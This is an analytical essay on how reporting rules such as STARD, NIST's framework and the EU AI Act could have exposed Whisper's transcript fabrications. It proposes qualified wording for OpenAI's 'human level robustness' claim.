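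The US standards institute, NIST, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Organisations that follow it document their test sets and measures, test systems in conditions similar to actual use, and record the limits of their results. They choose which tests to run and how to format the report.

The European Union's AI Act makes some reporting compulsory. Providers of high-risk systems will have to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is, which measures of accuracy they used, and any known circumstances that could affect accuracy. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. General transcription isn't on the list. The Act doesn't specify how to measure accuracy, so a provider of a high-risk speech system could report a word error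 rate but no fabrication rate.

The next table compares these documents with the main STARD items. "Partly" means that the document covers something related but less specific. The table leaves out system cards because their contents vary too much.

| STARD item | Model card, as proposed | BenchmarkCard | NIST framework | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
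| Choice and mix of cases | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Index test, with version and settings | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Reference standard | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Blinding | No | No | No | No |
| Indeterminate and missing results | No | No | No | No |
| Flow of cases through the study | No | No | No | No |
| Table of counts | Partly | No | No | No |
| Margins of error | Yes | No | Yes | No |
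| Variation between groups | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Adverse events | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Limits on where the results apply | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AI developers could fill most of the gaps with little work, since they already have the counts and know which outputs they excluded. But radiologists had the same kind of information, and most still left out the table of counts and how they handled unclear results after their journal made the checklist compulsory. A buyer or regulator who wants those items would probably have to refuse reports that lack them.

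## Which reporting rules would have exposed Whisper's fabrications

OpenAI didn't have to follow any reporting rules when it released Whisper in September 2022, three years before Sounderajah and colleagues published the AI version of the STARD checklist. If a regulator or a large customer had insisted on a STARD-style report, following some of the rules would have produced a fabrication rate. Others would have shown only that OpenAI hadn't published one, and several would have made no difference.

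The answers below are inferred from OpenAI's documents and from later tests by other researchers. If OpenAI ran tests that it never published, a duty to disclose them would have revealed more. The documents also cover more than one model. A copy of the model card on Mintlify dates the first models to September 2022 and large-v2 to December 2022, and the current version of the paper mostly reports results for large-v2.

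### Eight rules applied to the 2022 release

In this table, "shows the gap" means that readers could have seen that OpenAI had published no measurement of fabrications.

| Rule | What OpenAI would have published | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use and sampling | Researchers are the main users and developers are possible ones; the test data are existing datasets | Shows the gap | OpenAI hoped for voice interfaces, and the datasets were not a sample of their audio |
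| Mix of cases | Share of silence, clips without speech and speakers with speech disorders in each dataset | Shows the gap | The number of clips without speech would have been close to zero |
| Fabrications as a separate outcome | Share of transcripts with invented text | Gives a rate | Somebody would have had to look for invented text |
| Clips without speech | Share of these clips that yield text | Gives a rate | Any text is an error, and the rate is high |
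| Repeated runs | Word error rate (WER) in each run | Changes nothing by itself | The average hardly moves when one invented sentence replaces another |
| Results for subgroups | WER for each group of speakers | Changes nothing by itself | WER mixes fabrications with other errors |
| Margins of error | An interval around each WER | Changes nothing | A precise WER still doesn't count fabrications |
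| Field sample | At release, a statement that none existed; later, a field error rate | Shows the gap, then gives a rate | The public wasn't using Whisper before its release |

OpenAI stated an intended use in 2022. ETCentric's *OpenAI Rolls Out Open-Source Speech Recognition System* quotes OpenAI as saying that the primary intended users were AI researchers. But in the announcement, OpenAI also hoped that developers would "add voice interfaces to a much wider set of applications". A voice interface may be running much of the time in a room where nobody is talking to it. In a STARD report, both statements would have appeared near a description of the test data, where a careful reader could have noticed that the data suited the researchers better than the developers.

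To follow the rule on reporting the mix of cases, OpenAI could have run a voice detector over its test sets and listed how much of each was silent. Koenecke and colleagues did this for their interviews and found that the recordings of speakers with aphasia contained far more silence. Most of OpenAI's datasets would have had zero clips without speech, and listing that zero in a table would have made the missing test easier to notice. The entry for speakers with speech disorders would often have been "not recorded", which is also useful to know.

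An easy way to report fabrications separately is to split the WER into substituted, deleted and inserted words. Wang and colleagues note that researchers commonly use the rate of inserted words to measure fabrication in transcripts of speech. Scoring software already counts these words, so OpenAI could have published the insertion rate without running a new test. But a stray "the" is also an insertion, so the rate would have been only weak evidence of fabrication. To get a fabrication rate, somebody would have had to read the transcripts that were longer than the human ones. That rate would probably have been low for volunteers reading sentences aloud and higher for long interviews.

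OpenAI already had the audio it needed to follow the rule on clips without speech, since Whisper's training data included such clips. Radford and colleagues had evidently looked at how Whisper handled silence, because they added a second check alongside its no-speech probability. To follow the rule, they would only have had to publish how often the finished software still wrote text for clips without speech.

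Aparin and colleagues later tested Whisper's small model, which was part of the original release. With the same kind of two-part filter as OpenAI's software, the model treated 72.6% of 26,963 clips without speech as speech. OpenAI's result would have depended on its filter and the sounds it chose, but even a rate a quarter as high would have stood out beside a WER of 2.7%.

A small test can detect a rate this high. OpenAI used 25 recordings to compare Whisper with professional transcribers. If it had also tried 25 clips of noise, and Whisper had written text for 18 of them, the 95% confidence interval would have run from about 51% to 88%. That estimate would have been very imprecise, but enough to warn a developer.

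Repeated runs are more useful for finding fabrications once someone is looking for them than for revealing that they exist. Koenecke and colleagues ran Whisper twice and found invented text in 312 transcripts, which came from 187 audio segments. On average, one run caught 156 of those segments and the second added 31. They could use differences between runs as a warning sign because they were already looking for fabrications. A developer who only compared the WER of two runs would have learned little. The developer could also have kept the randomness setting at zero in every run, as Barański and colleagues did to get repeatable output, and reported that the runs agreed.

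Results for subgroups would have had the same weakness. Radford and colleagues reported a separate WER of 16.2% for CORAAL, a collection of interviews with African American speakers, but that figure doesn't show how many of the errors were fabrications. Comparing fabrication rates also takes many recordings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between speakers with aphasia and the control group (1.7% against 1.2%), a developer would need about 9,000 segments from each group, even if all of them were independent.

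Margins of error wouldn't have revealed any fabrications, though they would have weakened OpenAI's claim about human accuracy, because chance can greatly affect a result based on only 25 recordings.

### Disclosure or a new measurement

The rules on intended use, the mix of cases, and margins of error mostly require a developer to describe tests it has already run. OpenAI could have satisfied them within days. The rules on clips without speech, fabrications, and field samples require new measurements. Repeated runs and subgroup results also require extra work, but they reveal a fabrication rate only if the developer counts fabrications in each run or group.

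Disclosure might have been enough in principle. Whisper was free to download, so anyone who saw a column of zeros could have run it on a recording of an empty room. But an outsider would have needed the time and interest to run the test properly. OpenAI had disclosed in its paper that Whisper sometimes hallucinated, yet the first large outside count of these hallucinations didn't appear until 2024, after many people had begun using the model.

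Exposing the fabrications would therefore have required two rules, one making OpenAI test clips without speech and one making it count fabrications separately. A good voice detector in front of the model can nearly eliminate text on silent clips, but the model may still add a sentence to a recording of speech. Every segment in the study by Koenecke and colleagues came from a person's speech, so testing only silent clips would have missed all of the fabrications they found. Counting fabrications only on OpenAI's existing datasets would have left out silent clips.

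Of the new rules, the one requiring a test on clips without speech was the most likely to expose the problem before release. The test required the least work, Whisper failed often on such clips, and nobody would have had to judge whether a sentence was invented or misheard. But a hospital would have learned more from a count of fabrications in ordinary conversation, since it wants to transcribe conversations.

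Among the disclosure rules, the one on the mix of cases would have been the closest substitute for the missing test, because it would have shown readers exactly what that test was.

### The cost of the missing tests

Koenecke and colleagues used nearly 40 hours of existing recordings with human transcripts. Computing time would have cost almost nothing. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's current GPT-Transcribe model costs $0.0045 per minute, so 40 hours of audio would cost about $11, or $22 for two runs.

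Listening takes much longer. If a person needs three minutes to check one minute of audio, 40 hours of recordings would take 120 hours, or three working weeks. A program that selects suspicious segments would reduce the listening time, though somebody should also check a random sample of the rest. These checks would have been a small addition to a project that trained on 680,000 hours of audio and bought transcripts from five professional services.

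OpenAI might not have been able to use the same recordings, because the AphasiaBank archive licenses them only for research. But Radford and colleagues at OpenAI had already run Whisper on full-length CORAAL interviews, which also come with human transcripts. They could reasonably have asked a reviewer to compare Whisper's output with those transcripts and mark every invented sentence.

OpenAI wouldn't have needed transcripts for the clips without speech. Someone would have had to confirm that a sample of the clips contained no voices, and a program could then have counted the outputs that contained words. Public sound collections already offered thousands of suitable clips.

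A field sample was harder to obtain in 2022. The nearest substitute was ordinary web audio that nobody had cut to fit the speech. Radford and colleagues had already divided their 680,000 hours of training audio into 30-second segments. They could have kept a few sources out of training and tested 3,000 random segments from them, or 25 hours of audio. If the true fabrication rate had been 3.5% per segment, this test would have measured it to within about 0.7 percentage points. The result would have applied to web videos and not to hospitals, but the sample would have included pauses, music and noise in the proportions found online.

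After the release, OpenAI could have sampled its own real use of Whisper, which was heavy. Koenecke and colleagues cite news reports that Whisper transcribed over a million hours of YouTube videos for GPT-4's training data. In the model card for large-v3, OpenAI writes that it trained that model partly on 4 million hours of audio that large-v2 had transcribed. A random sample of 3,000 segments would have been fewer than one in 100,000 of the segments in that audio. OpenAI had access to the recordings and a strong reason to check the transcripts against them, since a model trained on transcripts with made-up text may learn to produce such text itself.

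### Objections to a duty to report

Defenders of a general-purpose release can argue that, unlike a medical test with its intended patients, it has no defined population of users. OpenAI couldn't know whether people would use Whisper to transcribe podcasts, lectures or consultations. It acknowledges in the model card that "it is impossible to restrict access" to intended uses after a release.

This is a good reason not to demand a single field error rate or make a general claim. "Human level robustness" means little unless the reader knows which recordings and conditions it covers. Developers of self-driving cars face a similar problem and describe an operational design domain, the roads, weather and traffic in which a car is meant to drive. Lin and colleagues regard this description as part of the safety claim. A speech developer could likewise publish separate error rates for interviews,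 meetings and silence. The rate for silence is useful for every application, since the correct transcript of an empty room is always blank.

OpenAI also warned people about fabrications in both the paper and the model card, and it deserves credit for including warnings it could have left out. But the paper's warning describes a transcript "entirely unrelated to the actual audio", which a user would probably notice. Koenecke and colleagues mostly found otherwise accurate transcripts with an extra phrase or sentence, which are harder to spot. A user checking for the failure described in the paper could have missed these additions.

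The warnings also don't include how often transcripts contain fabricated text. Occasional checks may be enough for many purposes if the rate is one transcript in a million, but if it is one in 70, somebody has to compare every important transcript with the audio.

A third argument is that responsibility lies with the companies that build products with the model. Microsoft takes this position on its page for gpt-4o-mini-transcribe, a later OpenAI model it also offers. It says the models are "not specifically designed or evaluated for all downstream purposes" and tells developers to evaluate accuracy and safety themselves. In its guide for customers replacing Whisper, OpenAI sensibly recommends measuring WER on representative recordings, checking names of medicines and account numbers for exact matches, and running the same clips through the old and new models.

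OpenAI can't measure Whisper's error rate on a hospital's consultations, because only the hospital has access to them. But every customer needs to know how often Whisper invents text when the audio is silent. It is wasteful for a thousand companies to measure this separately, and some of them won't do it. The developer should test the common conditions once, and each customer should work out how often those conditions occur in its own recordings. Customers would then have to run their own tests only for conditions the developer had not covered.

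OpenAI has since shown that a developer can run the test on noise and silence that Salama described, although it published only percentage reductions.

The most serious objection to heavier reporting requirements is that they may discourage companies from releasing models openly. Because OpenAI chose to let people download Whisper, Wang and colleagues could retrain individual parts of the model, and Aparin and colleagues could trace fabrications to its internal signals. If a reporting duty had persuaded OpenAI to keep the model private, outsiders would have lost a way to study and repair the problem.

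The two decisive tests would have taken weeks, so they seem unlikely to have changed the decision of a company that size. Another large company, NVIDIA, has published a similar test in the card for *Canary 180M Flash*, a speech recogniser that anyone can download and use commercially. Under "hallucination robustness", the card reports that the model wrote 91.52 characters per minute when run on 48 hours of audio from MUSAN, a collection that includes music and noise. The card also gives the WER at four noise levels and for speakers of different genders and ages, with the number of recordings in each group. Only 33 recordings came from speakers whose gender was listed as "other", so readers can see that the WER of 25.04% for that group is very uncertain.

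NVIDIA's example doesn't prove that a student or a small charity could afford the same tests. The duty to test could therefore apply to claims instead of releases. Anyone could publish a model labelled "fabrication rate not measured", but a developer would have to run the tests before advertising human-level robustness.

Some developers would also complete a checklist without learning anything. According to Mintlify's copy, Whisper's model card already follows the framework that Mitchell and her colleagues proposed, which asks for separate results for different groups. OpenAI writes that error rates may be higher for speakers of some genders, races or ages, but it doesn't give those rates in the card.

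A customer can't tell from NVIDIA's measurement of 91.52 characters per minute how often a silent recording would produce text. That rate is about the same as writing "thank you" ten times a minute. The model might have written a little on nearly every clip, or repeated itself many times on a few and written nothing on the rest. Some of the text could even be correct if the music included singing.

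The rules would therefore have to state which results developers must report, as well as which topics to cover. For clips without speech, developers should report how many they tested, how many led the model to produce words and what settings they used. They should also report how often the model left out real speech under the same settings. Developers would eventually train their models to do well on a fixed public set of clips, so an independent tester should keep some clips private. A determined company could still find a flattering test, but these measures would make an uninformative answer easier to recognise.

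### What a qualified claim contains

A qualified robustness claim states what the evidence covers. Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" for systems in use, which matches the claimed ability to the event that evaluators count, the opportunities for that event to occur, the conditions of use, how the data arose and the comparison. The next table applies these parts to a speech recogniser, with examples from the study by Koenecke and colleagues. The interval roughly allows for the many segments from each speaker.

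| Part | Example | What a reader could get wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | OpenAI's hosted Whisper service, default settings, language set to English | Expecting the same result from a downloaded copy without the silence check |
| Population | Adults in the United States, with and without aphasia, in interviews | Applying the rate to meetings or consultations |
| Sampling | Nearly 40 hours from 437 people in a research archive | Taking the recordings for a random sample of use |
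| Error counted | Phrases or sentences that nobody spoke | Confusing fabrications with misheard words |
| Unit of counting | Segments of about ten seconds | Expecting the same rate for a whole conversation |
| Reference standard | Human transcripts, with manual review of segments that a program flagged | Assuming that somebody checked every segment |
| Rate with interval | 1.4% in at least one of two runs (about 1.1% to 1.7%) | Treating small differences between systems as real |
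| Conditions untested | Recordings without speech, whole conversations, other languages | Assuming that the system is safe in those conditions |
| Date | April and May 2023 | Applying the rate to a later version |

OpenAI's "human level" claim also needs a comparison that specifies which people and which errors it covers. The company had transcripts of the same 25 recordings from Whisper and from professionals, so it could have counted the invented sentences in each. If Whisper had invented several and the professionals none, Whisper would have been much less reliable despite having nearly the same WER.

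A developer can enter "not tested" for most parts, and an honest entry shows a customer where to start testing. The developer must still give the version, the error counted, the unit and the date, because a rate has no clear meaning without them.

### OpenAI's sentence, rewritten twice

In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that Whisper "approaches human level robustness and accuracy on English speech recognition". With what the company had published by the time of release, it could have written:

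In OpenAI's 2022 tests, with the settings in its paper, Whisper made about half as many word errors as models specialised for LibriSpeech when both were tested on other speech datasets. With the same settings, its word accuracy was close to that of professional transcribers on 25 English recordings. Whisper sometimes writes text that nobody spoke. OpenAI has not measured how often it does this, and has not tested it on recordings without speech.

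The comparison with professional transcribers was part of the original evidence. InfoQ (2022) quoted its conclusion in October, two months before large-v2 came out. The passage leaves out exact error rates because most of the rates now in the paper are for large-v2. It also assumes that OpenAI had no unpublished fabrication rate. If the company had one, the second half should have included it.

The first version includes OpenAI's large improvement over earlier models, so a developer choosing between them would still have had a good reason to pick Whisper. It leaves out the word "robustness" because readers could take it to include silence and noise, which the tests didn't cover.

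With a few weeks of extra work, OpenAI could have written something like this:

> Whisper's word accuracy came close to that of professional transcribers on 25 English recordings. In interviews with American adults, some of whom had aphasia, 1.4% of ten-second segments were given text that nobody had spoken in at least one of two runs (95% confidence interval about 1.1% to 1.7%). The small Whisper model wrote text for about 73% of clips without speech. OpenAI has not tested Whisper on medical consultations or whole conversations.

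These numbers are stand-ins from later studies by Koenecke and colleagues and by Aparin and colleagues. They come from different versions of Whisper and different settings, and OpenAI's own figures in 2022 would have differed. A complete statement would also name the model, settings and date for each result, probably in a linked table. But the passage shows how much a small study would have changed the message. A clinic that read it would know it had to remove silence before transcribing, check transcripts against the audio and run a trial on its own consultations.

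Some countries require drug companies to list side effects in their advertisements, and people still buy the drugs, so OpenAI could write an announcement like this even if nobody else does. In practice, though, others will shorten the statement.

### How qualifications get lost

The abstract of OpenAI's own paper omits some of the qualifications made later in the text. In the section on human performance, Radford and colleagues conclude that Whisper's English speech recognition is "not perfect but very close to human-level accuracy". In the abstract, they write that the models approach human accuracy and robustness, without mentioning English or the 25 recordings. They warn about hallucination near the end of the paper. They also advise researchers to test systems on unfamiliar data to avoid "over-stating the capabilities of machine learning systems".

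The announcement restored the word "English", but news coverage dropped it. *Whisper Is a Python-Based Robust Open Source Multilingual Speech Recognition Network*, published by *Hackster*, reported that a multilingual system approached human-level robustness and accuracy "for speech recognition tasks". A reader could easily conclude that the claim covered every language, although OpenAI had compared Whisper with human transcribers only in English. InfoQ repeated "very close to human-level accuracy" but left out the "not perfect" that came before it.

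Warnings can weaken in the same way when another company distributes a model. OpenAI recommends against using Whisper in high-risk domains. Microsoft, in its catalogue entry *openai-whisper-large*, advises that the model "should be used with caution" in those domains. A hospital could follow Microsoft's advice and still use Whisper where OpenAI recommends against it.

OpenAI's newer claims have lost details too. In December 2025, Salama named the internal test behind the claim that the new transcription model reduced hallucinations by about 90%. OpenAI's *New Audio Model Snapshots in the Realtime-API*, a short post to developers about the same model, lists an "89% reduction in hallucinations compared to whisper-1" but doesn't mention the test. Lack of space can't fully explain the omission, because OpenAI named the dataset, Common Voice, for the next item in the post, a 35% reduction in word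 errors for a different model.

These few cases suggest that people tend to copy the clause with the result and leave out the sentences around it. A developer can allow for this by putting the most important qualification in that clause, where it is much harder to lose than in a separate warning at the end of a long document. For example, a company that writes "word accuracy" instead of "accuracy" adds only one word and shows readers what it measured.

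A one-line version can't include all nine parts of a qualified claim. It can leave the settings, reference standard and interval to a linked page. But it should keep the error that the test counted and the kind of recordings, and it should mention any serious error that the headline figure hides, with its rate or a statement that nobody has measured it. For Whisper in 2022, that could have been:

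> Whisper nears human word accuracy on English test recordings but sometimes adds sentences nobody spoke, at an unknown rate.

This has 19 words, two fewer than OpenAI's original sentence. A journalist could still cut the second half, but would have to do it deliberately. The 2025 claim needs only the words "on our test of noise and silence", followed by the share of clips with invented text for each of the two models.
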